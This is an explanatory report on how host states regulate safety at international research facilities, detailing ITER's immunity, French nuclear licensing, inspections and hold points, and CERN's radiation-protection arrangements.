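# Who regulates the safety of international research facilities: ITER, CERN and a possible joint AI project

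## Why can a host state not simply regulate an international organisation?

An international organisation, such as the United Nations, is a body that states create by treaty. It has legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property, apply for licences and bring lawsuits in its own name. A few international organisations run large research facilities. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and CERN operates particle accelerators on both sides of the French-Swiss border. Each handles radioactive material close to people who have no say in how the organisation works.

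If a private company ran ITER or CERN, the host state (the country where the site is located) would write the safety rules, send inspectors, halt dangerous work and take offenders to court. It cannot do any of this to an international organisation on its own authority, because it has promised by treaty not to. France and Switzerland still oversee radiation safety at the two sites, but under special agreements. These agreements are also relevant to AI, since some proposals would give control of the most capable AI systems to an organisation owned by several states, which would also need a regulator.

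### Why states grant immunity

When states build a facility together, it usually stands in one of them. The host state has police, courts and a tax office within reach of the site, while the other owners have only their seats on the governing council. Immunity removes that advantage by protecting the organisation from national courts and enforcement officers. The lawyer Grammatico-Vidal, in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, derives immunity from the legal equality of the members, citing a United Nations legal memorandum for the point that the host would otherwise dominate the rest. She was head legal advisor at Agence ITER France, the French agency that supports the project.

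According to Nuclear Engineering International, Europe bears 45.6% of ITER's construction costs and the six other members 9.1% each, mostly by delivering components, systems and buildings, with little cash. A government that ships a giant magnet to Provence wants to know that a French court cannot impound it in an unrelated dispute. ITER's 2006 *Agreement on the privileges and immunities* bars state parties from requisitioning, confiscating or expropriating the organisation's property, wherever it is. *Mise en œuvre, au CERN, de la directive européenne sur la radioprotection* (Forkel-Wirth, Algoet and colleagues, 2016), a paper by CERN's own radiation protection staff, likewise describes immunity as a guard against direct influence by any single member state.

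This reasoning is hardest to accept for safety. People who live near a facility can fairly object that a radiation inspector does not threaten anyone's independence. The treaties give this objection some support. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), CERN's agreement with Switzerland, grants immunity only as far as the organisation needs it to do its work. However, a host that may refuse a permit can use the refusal to win something unrelated to radiation, and the other members have no way to tell whether its regulator is being cautious or obstructive. The general law of immunity does not resolve this problem, so the states concerned have had to negotiate safety oversight separately for each site.

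### What immunity stops

Under CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization* (2004), no agent of the public authorities, including an inspector, may enter CERN without the express consent of the Director-General, who runs the organisation, or an authorised representative. Switzerland had accepted this rule, known as inviolability, for its own officials in 1955. ITER's premises are also inviolable, and at both organisations the protection covers archives and documents, so an inspector cannot insist on seeing a maintenance log. ITER is immune from administrative constraint as well as from the courts, so a regulator's order to stop welding would have no force unless ITER had agreed in some way to be bound by it.

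Criminal prosecution is also difficult. Staff of both organisations have immunity for what they do, say and write in the course of their work, and they keep it after they leave. The Director-General has the immunity of a diplomat. The exceptions are narrow, and the main one is for road traffic. An engineer can therefore be taken to an ordinary court over a road accident, but not for signing off a faulty weld unless the organisation waives the immunity.

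An organisation can give up, or waive, its immunity in advance by treaty or in a single case. At ITER, the Council, on which all the members sit, makes the decision. At CERN, the Director-General decides for the staff and the Council decides for the Director-General. Both organisations must waive immunity where it would impede the course of justice, but only if a further condition is met. ITER's Council must find that the waiver is not against the interests of the organisation and its members, and at CERN the waiver must leave the purpose of the immunity intact. In each case the organisation's own officers or members make the judgement. According to Grammatico-Vidal, the immunity is absolute unless the organisation expressly renounces it, and a host state's parliament cannot change this through domestic law.

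France knowingly put itself in this position. It is not a direct party to the ITER treaty, because Euratom, the European atomic energy community, signed for Europe. French courts also disregard immunities that have not been properly incorporated into French law. The French government therefore concluded a separate treaty with ITER, the Headquarters Agreement, which parliament approved in February 2008.

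Host states kept some powers. Both organisations must cooperate with national authorities in the administration of justice and on matters such as public health and safety at work, and CERN may not shelter anyone the police want for a crime. In a fire or similar disaster, when there is no time to ask, the authorities may assume that the Director-General consents to their entry. CERN and its two hosts later set out rules for emergencies in a treaty, the *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016) in the UN's register. It allows French and Swiss rescue crews to enter on their own initiative after a serious accident, and a host state that believes its own security is in danger takes command. Uninvited entry is the exception, as CERN's own fire service handles nearly all emergencies on the site and can call in French or Swiss crews when it needs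 help. The Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord sous forme d'échange de lettres* (2018) gives the French government's figure of about five interventions a year there by the local French fire service. Switzerland also reserved the right in 1955 to take any precaution that its security requires, though it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow and agree with it on measures to protect the laboratory's interests.

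### The ground is still French or Swiss

The site remains part of the host state's territory and subject to its law. Immunity belongs to the organisation and to certain people who work for it. ITER's direct employees share its status, as do staff permanently seconded by its members. A welder who works there for a French construction company does not, and neither does a technician sent by a member's national agency under a service contract. Grammatico-Vidal states explicitly that both remain subject to ordinary law.

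CERN's site crosses the border between France and Switzerland, which complicates regulation. A 1965 convention gives each country's authorities jurisdiction over the part of the site on its own soil, except that police may cross the border inside the site in an emergency to stop an offence. In 2010 the two countries and CERN also had to agree which country's law governs firms whose employees work on both sides, according to a Swiss Federal Council message to parliament. Contractors outnumbered employed staff at CERN in 2016, by about 3,500 to 2,500, according to Forkel-Wirth and colleagues.

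Roy (2007) said in *Licensing procedure for LHC*, a presentation from CERN's safety unit, that national laws "are not applicable". This is a blunt but fair summary of CERN's own position, though a subcontractor would be unwise to rely on it.

### The two sites and their hazards

ITER has seven members: the European Union (through Euratom), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Their machine, at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vacuum chamber in which magnets confine a gas of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at about 100 million degrees until the nuclei fuse and give off neutrons. ITER had six of the core modules in place by July 2026 and expected to position the last in 2027, but BGR's *The Largest Human Project Ever Just Entered Its Final Reactor Phase* puts tritium operation at around 2039. The hazard to neighbours comes mainly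 from the tritium, which is radioactive, binds easily into water, is hard to contain and does harm when people breathe or swallow it. The neutrons also make the structure of the machine radioactive. In a presentation for ITER, Alejaldre (2012) put the tritium inventory at 4 kg. Because of the scale of that inventory, ITER was the first of some 250 tokamaks to fall into France's legal class for nuclear facilities, as *The ITER experimental facility* (2018) explains. Its publisher, IRSN, was then the French regulator's technical expert body. Fusion has no chain reaction that could run away, and according to *Livre blanc du Tritium & bilan des rejets de tritium* (2026), from the French nuclear safety regulator ASNR, a disturbance would either stop the fusion quickly or raise its power slightly. ITER's *Safety and the environment* puts exposure in normal operation at a thousandth of natural background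 radiation and rules out any need to evacuate neighbours even after a fire in the tritium plant. An older estimate for fusion reactors in general, in Europhysics News' *Fusion Reactor Safety* (1998), is that if about 1 kg of tritium escaped at ground level in the worst weather, the dose could exceed 100 millisieverts over an area of less than a square kilometre. That is five times what CERN allows one of its radiation workers in a year. ITER's figures may well be right for ITER, but somebody else has to check them because they come from the operator.

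CERN is older than ITER and its risks are milder. European states founded it by a convention of 1953, put it in Geneva and extended it into France in 1965, and by 2018 it had 22 members. It accelerates beams of particles to very high energies for physics experiments, including those at the Large Hadron Collider, and uses no nuclear fuel. The text on radiation safety that CERN (2010) put to its Council lists several sources of exposure: radiation that spreads into the surroundings while beams circulate, air and water that the machines have made radioactive and that leave the site, and "activated" materials, meaning equipment that the accelerators have made radioactive. The beam's own radiation ends when the operators switch it off, but activated steel stays radioactive, and workers have to handle it, store it and eventually send it to a waste site in one of the host states. Forkel-Wirth and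 colleagues give a CERN limit of 300 microsieverts a year for members of the public, with a planning target of 10. The limit for a worker is 20,000. French law does not place CERN in the same nuclear class as ITER.

### Two ways to let a regulator in

ITER's members solved this problem by agreeing in the founding treaty that ITER would observe French law in named fields, including nuclear safety and licensing. The Headquarters Agreement allows inspections on the site, in ITER's words, "notwithstanding the inviolability". French officials apply the same law to ITER as to other nuclear operators in those fields, but ITER keeps its immunity in all others.

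CERN writes its own radiation rules, which Forkel-Wirth and colleagues call a privilege, though it must take European directives and the host states' regulations into account. Under the Tripartite Agreement of 2010, the French and Swiss authorities examine CERN's rules and certify in writing that they protect people as well as national rules would. This arrangement exists partly because CERN's site crosses the border. Before that agreement, CERN had separate agreements with each host, and different rules applied on the French and Swiss parts of what is technically a single installation. France could not solve this by extending its own law, because part of the installation is in Switzerland.

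ITER's arrangement is formally stricter than CERN's because the operator does not help draft the law it must obey. CERN's depends more on how closely the host authorities examine what CERN submits. But formal strictness is a poor guide to what a regulator can do, so it is more useful to compare whether the host state, the organisation or both hold each of four powers.

A regulator's powers can include setting the rules and changing them later without asking the organisation. The strength of its power to inspect depends largely on whether officials can come unannounced, choose what to look at, and read documents that would otherwise be inviolable. For stopping work, an order that binds the operator is much stronger than a right to request a halt. The regulator's position is stronger still if the operator needs consent before it starts a dangerous step, because delay then hurts the operator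 rather than the regulator.

Immunity blocks a host state's power to punish an organisation, or make it pay for harm, more firmly than it blocks the state's other powers. Organisations usually offer arbitration in place of the courts. The judgment in *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (vLex), a case between contractors and CERN, treats that offer as the counterpart of immunity. Arbitration suits contractors but is less obviously useful to people living downwind of a facility. At ITER, neighbours were in a still weaker position when Grammatico-Vidal examined it, because the Paris Convention, the treaty that makes nuclear operators pay for accidents without proof of fault, covered fission but not fusion. Neighbours harmed by a tritium leak would have had to rely on a clause in ITER's own treaty, under which the Council approves the details of any compensation.

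## How did ITER come under French nuclear safety law?

ITER's members agreed in the 2006 founding treaty that the organisation would follow French safety law, before the organisation existed. France and ITER then settled the practical terms in the 2007 Headquarters Agreement, its annex and a 2009 protocol on labour inspectors. Under these texts, ITER must obey French law on almost everything that affects the safety of people living nearby, but France has limited means of enforcing it. French authorities can order the machine to stop but have little power to punish anyone.

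### The duty in the founding treaty

The ITER members chose Cadarache, in Provence, as the site in June 2005 after a stand-off over whether to build at Rokkasho in Japan instead. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), which put the draft treaty to EU governments, explains that because the site was in France, ITER would be a basic nuclear installation, the class of nuclear facility that needs a state licence, and would have to follow French safety and licensing rules. According to Grammatico-Vidal, two earlier fusion machines, the tokamaks JET in England and Tore Supra in France, came under industrial environmental law. One reason, she suggests, may be that countries classify such machines differently.

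Article 14 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007) requires ITER to "observe applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State", France, in seven fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency circulated the text as the treaty's official keeper. The fields are nuclear safety, radiation protection, the control of nuclear substances, licensing, the environment, the health and safety of workers and the public, and defence against malicious acts. They do not include tax law or the law on compensation for harm, which matters to people living nearby.

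Under Article 12(4), immunity does not lessen the duty of ITER, its Director-General or its staff to comply with these laws. Article 7 makes the Director-General responsible for safety and for obtaining permits. It also forbids the staff to take instructions from any government, but this ban does not affect the duties in Article 14. A Director-General who carries out a French safety order is therefore not being disloyal to the other members.

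Article 6 of the treaty prevents the other members from weakening the duty by outvoting Euratom on the Council. It requires Euratom's agreement for any Council decision on a matter related to Article 14. Without that requirement, the other six members could outvote Euratom under the draft voting rules described by the European Commission. During construction they have six of the nine votes, and a decision needs six. During operation they would have 14 of 20 and need 11. Article 6 lets Euratom block a decision that conflicts with French safety law, but Euratom cannot make the Council take one that supports it.

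### Why France needed its own agreement

These promises bind ITER and its members, and Euratom, not France, holds the European seat. If ITER ignored Article 14, Euratom would therefore have to raise the matter under the treaty's disputes clause. That clause is weak because it provides only for consultation and then mediation, normally by the chair of the Council, who writes a report with a recommendation. The dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

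ITER also had reason to want an agreement with France, because it was uncertain whether French courts would recognise its immunity. Grammatico-Vidal writes that it was unclear whether Euratom's signature alone could commit a member state on immunities and bring them into French law. The French parliament had never approved ITER's founding treaty. The Sénat had examined it only as a proposed decision of the EU Council (Pintat 2008, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*).

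The Headquarters Agreement solved both problems. France and ITER signed it on 7 November 2007, and it took effect on 9 April 2008. *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) contains the full text and its annex. Article 16 repeats the duty to comply with French law in the fields covered by Article 14 of the founding treaty, and ITER now owes that duty to France directly. Under Article 19, either side can take a dispute to arbitration if negotiation fails, so France does not need ITER's consent, whereas Euratom would under the founding treaty.

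French safety law could apply before these formalities were complete. A decision of the European Commission (2006) provided for the host state's safety laws to be observed while the members were still ratifying the treaty. Grammatico-Vidal explains that under French rules, ITER took on all the obligations of a nuclear operator on the day it applied for its construction licence.

### Who may enter the site

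ITER's premises are inviolable, so French inspectors need its consent to enter. Under the Headquarters Agreement, ITER gives that consent in advance. The French authorities and the Director-General agree on an inspection programme for each period, with a minimum and maximum number of visits, and the Director-General is treated as having consented to every inspection under it. For nuclear safety, the agreement set the range at five to ten visits a year and allowed France to propose a different one after the first twelve months. The programme covers unannounced as well as scheduled visits, and the agreement sets no notice period.

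The annual maximum does not apply to inspections that the Director-General requests or that follow the French authorities' discovery of an anomaly. After such a discovery, ITER's consent to further inspections lasts until ITER and the authorities agree that it has carried out all the corrective measures. However, officials who come for any other purpose, such as a tax inquiry, need the Director-General's permission each time, except in a fire or similar emergency.

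The annex also lets the French authorities take their own samples and run any tests needed on the installations, the environment and the staff to check that ITER is complying with the law. ITER must send periodic reports, supply radiation data on request and report without delay any incident that affects safety or could expose people to significant radiation. The authorities' access to documents is weaker, because the advance consent covers buildings and premises but not ITER's archives and documents, which remain inviolable. If ITER is reluctant to hand over a file, an inspector has to rely on ITER's general duty to follow French nuclear law.

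Workplace safety has separate rules, because the annex required a further protocol for labour inspectors. The Sénat's *Protocole additionnel, sous forme d’échange de lettres, à l’Accord de siège* (2009) sets out the terms that the French research minister and the Director-General agreed in January 2009. The inspectors and the Director-General set a programme of visits each year, and the inspectors may also visit after a particular event. A representative of ITER accompanies them. They can question anyone who works on the site and read the health and safety records that French law requires, from a list drawn up with the Director-General. They then send their observations to the Director-General, who undertakes to act on them as soon as possible. According to ITER, the French parliament approved the protocol in April 2010, and the official journal published it that July.

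Either side can end the protocol with six months' notice. ITER would still have to obey French workplace safety law, and the general inspection rules in the Headquarters Agreement would still apply. Neither side can cancel that agreement separately, because it lasts as long as the founding treaty. The protocol gives no power to fine ITER or halt a dangerous job, so a labour inspector who met resistance would have to use the powers in the annex.

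### If ITER refuses entry or ignores a demand

Neither the Headquarters Agreement nor its annex authorises nuclear inspectors to force entry, for example by breaking a lock or calling the police to clear the way. If guards turned inspectors away from a visit within the programme, ITER would be breaking the agreement, and it could not claim that the visit violated its premises, since it had already consented. The inspectors' remedy would be the general procedure for disagreements.

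That procedure begins with regular meetings, where the two sides must try to resolve any dispute about workers' safety or public health before turning to arbitration. If the French authorities believe that ITER is breaching Article 14 or the annex, they notify it of the corrective measures they consider necessary and set a period for finding a solution. If no solution is found in that period, Article 12 of the annex entitles them to take or impose any protective measure. In an emergency, this includes ordering ITER to stop operating its installations temporarily. If the risk is serious and imminent, they may act at once.

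This power to suspend operation is the strongest that France obtained over ITER. The French authorities can use it without a vote of the Council or a court order, and ITER accepted it by treaty, so it cannot dismiss a suspension order as interference by its host. The word "operation" fits a running reactor better than a construction site, so an order to stop assembly would have to rest on the broader phrase "any protective measure". France also has a simpler way to control construction, because its regulator can withhold the consent that ITER needs before taking certain steps.

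ITER could openly defy a suspension order, though this is unlikely. Article 4 of the Headquarters Agreement, published in the Journal officiel de la République française, makes ITER immune from enforcement, including provisional administrative constraint, so French officials could not seize its equipment to enforce the order. France could go to arbitration and win, but the agreement lifts ITER's immunity only for awards made under a clause of the separate 2006 treaty on privileges and immunities, and it is not clear that an award under the Headquarters Agreement would qualify.

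In practice, ITER would find it hard to defy a French safety order. Contractors' employees, who have no immunity, do much of the work on the site, and a construction firm that kept working despite the order would be liable under French law. ITER also needs French permits for every later stage. It cannot threaten to move, because the founding treaty fixes its headquarters at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance.

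### Could France fine or prosecute ITER?

France cannot do either unless ITER's Council waives the immunity. Article 4 of the Headquarters Agreement has four exceptions: an express waiver in a particular case, accidents and traffic offences involving ITER's vehicles, the enforcement of certain arbitral awards, and deductions from an employee's pay to settle a debt under a final court judgment. The last three do not cover breaches of nuclear safety law. A French authority might announce a fine and ITER might choose to pay it, but the authority could not force it to pay. A fine would also fall outside the annex's power to impose protective measures, because it punishes a past breach and does not reduce the hazard.

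Article 16 of the Headquarters Agreement preserves ITER's duty to obey safety law, but it probably does not remove the organization's immunity when ITER breaks a nuclear safety rule. A prosecutor could argue that it does, because the article's heading in French is "Exception to privileges and immunities". The article's wording gives this little support, since it preserves the duty without giving the courts jurisdiction over ITER, and Article 4 requires any renunciation of immunity to be express. Grammatico-Vidal takes the same general view of immunity, and she treats the waiver clause in Article 12(3) of the founding treaty as the means of giving effect to French law. If the duty to comply had already removed the immunity, ITER's members would not have needed a waiver clause for safety cases.

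The principal deputy has the same diplomatic immunity as the Director-General, so a prosecutor investigating a fatal accident would need a waiver to prosecute either of them.

Article 12(3) requires a waiver if the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would harm neither the purposes of the immunity nor the interests of ITER and its members. The Council decides whether these conditions are met, and under Article 6 of the IAEA text it must do so unanimously. Any one of the seven members can therefore prevent a trial, even if the suspect is its own national. France has no vote of its own and has to rely on Euratom to argue its case.

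If the Council refused a waiver, France could ask for arbitration under the Headquarters Agreement, which repeats the conditions for a waiver. The arbitrators would first have to decide whether they may review a judgement the treaty leaves to the Council, and neither text settles this. France could still inspect ITER, suspend its operations, withhold permits and prosecute any contractor involved.

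The Director-General is appointed for five years, and the Council can extend the appointment once by a unanimous vote. Euratom could therefore deny a second term to a Director-General who had neglected French safety law, but it could not dismiss one during the first term without the agreement of every other member.

### What could an injured neighbour claim?

A pedestrian hit by an ITER van can sue ITER in a French court, but a neighbour whose land is contaminated by a tritium leak cannot. Article 15 of the founding treaty requires ITER to "compensate appropriately or provide other remedies" for damage, but only as far as it is liable under "the relevant law", which the treaty does not identify. Under the same article, this promise does not waive ITER's immunity. The neighbour could send ITER a claim but would have no right to have a judge assess it. The Council must unanimously approve the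 details of compensation. The arbitration clause in the Headquarters Agreement does not directly help the neighbour, because it covers disputes between ITER and the French authorities.

The Paris Convention of 1960 gives people living near a fission reactor in France more protection than people living near ITER. The reactor's neighbours do not have to prove fault, all their claims go to one court, and the operator must carry insurance or another financial guarantee, as Grammatico-Vidal explains. The convention does not cover ITER because it defines nuclear fuel as fissionable material, essentially uranium and plutonium. According to its official commentary, as revised in 1982, the uses of fusion were not yet clear enough for the convention to cover it.

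The exclusion is also bad for ITER, because the convention limits how much an operator has to pay and for how long it remains liable. Grammatico-Vidal warned in 2009 that without those limits, a fusion operator could face unlimited claims that no insurer would cover. She considered it legally feasible to amend the convention, but this would need the agreement of its member states and could take several years. ITER's immunity would also have to be waived before anyone could use the new rights against it. A neighbour with a claim today would first need to check whether the convention has since been extended to fusion.

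If compensation for an accident exceeded ITER's annual operating budget and its insurance, its seven members would consult under Article 15 about increasing the budget, and they would have to approve any increase unanimously. Membership alone does not make any of them liable, so an injured neighbour could not compel a member to contribute on that basis. Each member also keeps whatever immunity it has in other countries.

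For fission plants, the Paris Convention makes the operator alone liable, which protects its suppliers from claims. ITER is outside the convention, so its suppliers lack that protection, and a neighbour could sue a construction firm or equipment maker in a French court under ordinary law. The neighbour would probably have to show that the firm, rather than ITER, caused the leak. Many components come from the members' own agencies, which might plead immunity. The firms also have less money than the states behind ITER, so suing them is a poor substitute for a claim against the operator.

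### What happens when the treaty ends?

ITER's immunity will matter less once the experiments are over. ITER must then make the installation ready for dismantling within five years, after which France takes over the installation and a fund to pay for dismantling it. ITER then bears no responsibility for the site, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Pintat gives an estimate of €565 million for dismantling, in 2005 prices.

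The annex also sets out who pays if the bill grows before the handover. ITER pays for increases caused by changes in its design, its schedule or international standards. France pays for increases caused by changes in its own rules on dismantling and radioactive waste, unless those changes follow from international standards.

The founding treaty took effect in October 2007 for 35 years, and the IAEA text reserves the last five for shutting the installation down. On that timetable, the shutdown would begin in 2037, about two years before BGR's date for the first operation with tritium. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but only by a unanimous decision at least six years before it expires, which means by October 2036. The Headquarters Agreement expires with the treaty. Unless all seven members agree to an extension, both will expire before ITER has finished the experiments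 for which France most needs its inspection and suspension powers.

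## How does the French regulator license and inspect ITER?

The French government licensed ITER by decree in November 2012, ten years after the regulator first gave an opinion on the design. Since then the regulator has controlled the project largely on its own authority. It set detailed conditions in 2013 and sends inspectors about five times a year, and ITER needs the regulator's consent before taking certain steps.

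### The application and the expert review

Before applying for a licence, an operator in France can ask the regulator for an opinion on its main safety choices. The CEA, the French state's atomic energy commission, did this for ITER in 2002, before the ITER organisation existed or the members had chosen a site. According to IRSN, an international team had finished a design in 2001 for an unspecified location, and the CEA adapted it to the conditions at Cadarache, including the earthquake risk. The regulator's opinion, dated 27 November 2002, is the earliest document in a list of licensing documents from ITER Organization (2026).

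ITER applied for a license on 31 January 2008. It applied to a government office, the Mission de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection, because the government would decide and the regulator would only advise. ITER filed a new version in March 2010 and updated it five times over the next thirteen months. The file was 6,000 pages long, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

IRSN did the detailed review for the regulator. From 2007 it also ran its own research programme, which adapted accident-simulation software to ITER's vacuum vessel and studied how gas and dust inside the vessel might explode. Joëlle Elbez-Uzan, the head of ITER's licensing team, said in the ITER Organization's *Another step toward licensing* that her team had to answer every question in detail. The regulator then put IRSN's report to about 30 outside experts on its standing group for nuclear installations other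 than reactors. They met on 30 November and 7 December 2011, according to the Groupe permanent d'experts' *Avis relatif à l'examen du dossier de demande d'autorisation de création* (2011).

The review left some issues open. ITER made written commitments in November 2011, and the regulator sent it further demands in June 2012. Many of these became legal conditions after the government granted the licence.

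### The public inquiry and the decree

Residents could comment at a public inquiry from 15 June to 4 August 2011, and the commission that ran it gave a favourable opinion on 9 September. Residents had to comment before the expert group met, so they did not know whether the experts would accept ITER's explosion analysis. The local information commission, which follows the site on behalf of the surrounding communities, also gave its opinion before the experts met, in July.

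ITER received the draft decree at the end of July 2012, according to ITER Organization, and sent its comments in September. The ministry formally asked the regulator for its opinion on 23 October. A week later the regulator's commissioners heard a representative of the local information commission and then ITER. On 6 November all five signed a favourable opinion, ASN's *Avis n°2012-AV-0172 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 6 novembre 2012* (2012). They added only that whoever dismantles ITER should be fully involved in the technical and financial choices that affect dismantling, from the design stage onwards.

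Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault signed the decree three days later. Two of its requirements were stricter than in the draft attached to the regulator's opinion. In the draft, ITER's design had to "aim to" limit the consequences of certain accidents, while the published decree requires it to limit them. The draft also let the regulator decide whether to ask, before authorising operation, for proof that the system for removing tritium from the air worked. The published decree makes that proof compulsory.

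*Décret no 2012-1248 du 9 novembre 2012* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2012) allows ITER to hold at most 4 kg of tritium, about 1 kg of it in the vacuum vessel, and caps fusion power at 700 megawatts. It names five accidents whose consequences ITER must limit, such as a fire in the tritium building that spreads to a glove box, and four that it must prevent altogether, such as the fall of the lift that carries radioactive components between floors. ITER must review the safety of the whole installation every ten years.

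The decree allowed ITER to create the installation, but ITER still owed the regulator several of the demonstrations on which the installation's safety depended. *French Regulators Give ITER Go-Ahead* (2012), an announcement from the time, therefore went too far in claiming that the decree "confirms the safety" of the installation.

### The 2013 decision and its hold points

ASN listed these missing demonstrations in its *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013), which it amended in 2015 and 2017. ASN could issue the decision without a minister's signature. The decision cites 31 of ITER's commitments from 2011 and 16 of the regulator's demands from 2012. ITER commented on the draft in July 2013, and a three-week public consultation that autumn drew no comments.

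The decision contains about 70 numbered requirements. Some set engineering limits, such as that the system that removes tritium from the air must be at least 99% efficient in normal operation and at least 90% efficient during a fire that could affect it. Others require ITER to send a quarterly progress report, including a list of coming activities that would be hard to reverse, and a monthly list of construction defects. ITER must also take account of the project's international character when it supervises suppliers, including the members' own agencies.

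The regulator's strongest tool in the decision is the hold point, a specified step that ITER may not begin without the regulator's consent. The original three were pouring the concrete slab that supports the tokamak, building the cell for the neutral beam injectors (which heat the plasma), and assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat, the large vacuum container around it. Each of these steps would be very expensive to undo, and the slab, for example, would be hard to thicken once the reactor was standing on it.

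The slab shows how a hold point works. ITER had to demonstrate, among other things, that the supports were robust and that no accident in the building's galleries could release helium and radioactive material together. The regulator asked IRSN in January 2014 to assess ITER's answers, and IRSN (2014) replied on 5 June. The regulator made its decision on 10 July (ASN, *Décision n° 2014-DRC-028511 du 10 juillet 2014*, 2014). ASN (2016) made another decision on the hold point for the neutral beam cell.

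Assembly is the most demanding of the three. At least a year before it plans to start, ITER must submit evidence on subjects such as the risk of an explosion if air or water enters the vacuum vessel, how well ultrasound checks find defects, and the design margins of parts that nobody will be able to inspect later. ITER asked for consent in February 2021, and the regulator withheld it in January 2022 (ASN, *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat*, 2022).

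The hold point for tokamak assembly is awkwardly defined. Under the 2013 decision, assembly starts when ITER installs the first piece of the tokamak, including the vacuum vessel. Yet ASNR recorded in its annual report for 2025 that three of the vessel's nine sectors were already in the tokamak pit, and also that assembly of the vessel "may only begin after authorisation". The regulator evidently does not count lowering a sector into the pit as assembling the vessel.

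### The consents ITER still needs

The decree requires some of ITER's future approvals, and the 2013 decision requires the others. The regulator decides on each one without a further vote by the government or ITER's Council.

| Step | What ITER must do beforehand | How it gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of the tokamak | Submit the missing safety demonstrations at least a year ahead | Regulator's consent |
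| First hydrogen plasma | Describe the operations, their risks, the waste and any radioactive sources | Goes ahead if the regulator makes no comment within a year |
| Hydrogen-helium phase | Update that file and estimate radiation doses for every workstation | Regulator's consent |
| First delivery of tritium | Show that the system for removing tritium from air performs as expected | Regulator's authorisation |
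| First deuterium plasma, which counts as the official start of operation | Show the same, if it has not already done so, and complete the operating safety file | Regulator's authorisation |
| First deuterium-tritium plasma | Update the relevant documents from the licence application | Regulator's authorisation |

The first hydrogen plasma is the only step in this list for which the regulator's silence counts as agreement. That is reasonable for a step that uses no tritium, but it means an overstretched regulator could let the step go ahead without making a decision.

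The decree also gives ITER 25 years from publication, until November 2037, to produce its first deuterium plasma. BGR puts operation with tritium at around 2039, so ITER has little room for further delay.

The list may soon change. In 2024 ITER presented a new project plan with different operating phases and some design changes. According to ASNR, ITER now finds it difficult to produce one conclusive safety case for the machine's whole life, and proposes to build the case in stages, using what it learns in each phase to justify the next. It was due to apply in 2026 to amend the 2013 decision, and to reapply for consent to assemble the vessel.

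There is a good argument for working in stages, because no one has run a machine like this and some questions about the plasma can only be answered by experiment. But the regulator would approve early steps before seeing the full safety case for tritium. By the time it saw that case, the members would have spent billions more on the machine, and refusing would be much harder.

### What inspectors look for

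Inspectors visited ITER five times in 2025 and, according to ITER Organization (2024), five times in 2020. Five was the minimum the Headquarters Agreement originally set. For comparison, the regulator's Marseille division carried out 106 inspections of basic nuclear installations across its region in 2025, according to ASNR (2026).

After each visit, the division sends ITER's Director-General a letter with its findings and demands, and publishes the letter online. The letters on six visits between May 2025 and July 2026 contain 36 demands, none of them in the category that ITER must treat as a priority. Three of the six visits were unannounced.

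Most of the demands concern paperwork, which ITER will eventually need to prove that parts it can no longer reach are sound. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026), for example, describes a weld on a neutral beam injector that lacked a required monitoring record. ITER chose to redo the weld, but the inspectors still wanted to know who checks such records, because testing the finished weld may not show that the welder met every requirement. They found the activities they checked broadly satisfactory.

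Other inspections dealt with the design. ITER now plans to use tungsten instead of beryllium for the vessel's inner wall, which requires a new system to put boron into the vessel. In ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 15 mai 2025* (2025), the regulator asked what new accidents the system could cause and whether boron dust could interfere with equipment meant to prevent hydrogen explosions. According to the same letter, the regulator has not accepted the neutron exposure limit of 10 neutrons per square centimetre per second for safety-related electronics.

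The inspectors also check ITER's internal oversight. In August 2025, ITER had two internal nuclear safety inspectors, who carried out about fifteen inspections a year across the site and the whole supply chain. In its *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 7 août 2025* (2025), ASNR doubted that this was enough for the growing amount of work and asked ITER to justify the number. In October, inspectors arrived unannounced to examine how ITER supervised its contractors. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 29 octobre 2025* (2025) reports that ITER had not finished setting up its new supervision system and that a camera had shown rust and poor welds in newly delivered pipes.

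### One inspection in detail: 3 December 2025

The regulator, ASNR, inspected ITER on 3 December 2025, focusing on design and construction. The inspectors examined a sample of defect reports and how ITER controlled its contractors. They also visited the space under the tokamak building, where pads protect the building from earthquakes; the pit, which held three vessel sectors; and the hall where workers were handling another sector. ASNR sent its findings on 23 December in its *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 3 décembre 2025* (2025).

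The most serious matter was a suspected fraud. Nine days before the inspection, ITER had told the regulator that a contractor might have cheated in making supports that ITER classes as important for safety. The contractor had worked under at least two separate contracts. ITER had suspended the work, and its first results seemed to confirm the suspicion. The problem involved a special paint that is easy to decontaminate. The regulator made four demands on this case:

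- the defect reports, once ITER had established the causes, with any changes to its controls on manufacturing;
- an account of how ITER had supervised the work;
- an explanation of what the paint was for and what rules governed its use;
- the results of ITER's checks on the contractor's other work.

Two more demands concerned defects that take years to resolve. In 2018 ITER found that some of the earthquake pads had come away from the slab above them, and it was supposed to measure the gap every quarter. The measurements showed the gap closing, but ITER had none for the summer of 2025. The regulator asked how ITER linked the measurements to the original defect report and whether the missing one counted as a formal breach. It also asked for ITER's general procedure for tracking defects over long periods.

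The regulator's last demand was that ITER show how an unexpected movement had affected the slab anchoring of a temporary column that holds the vessel sectors in position. The column and the sectors moved when ITER lowered the second sector into the pit in 2025. ITER added support before lowering the third, which kept the movement within acceptable limits.

ITER had two months to reply to the letter and had to give a date for each commitment it made. However, several of the demands are for documents that are due only when ITER has finished its analysis, so ITER largely decides the timing. The letter does not require ITER to stop work.

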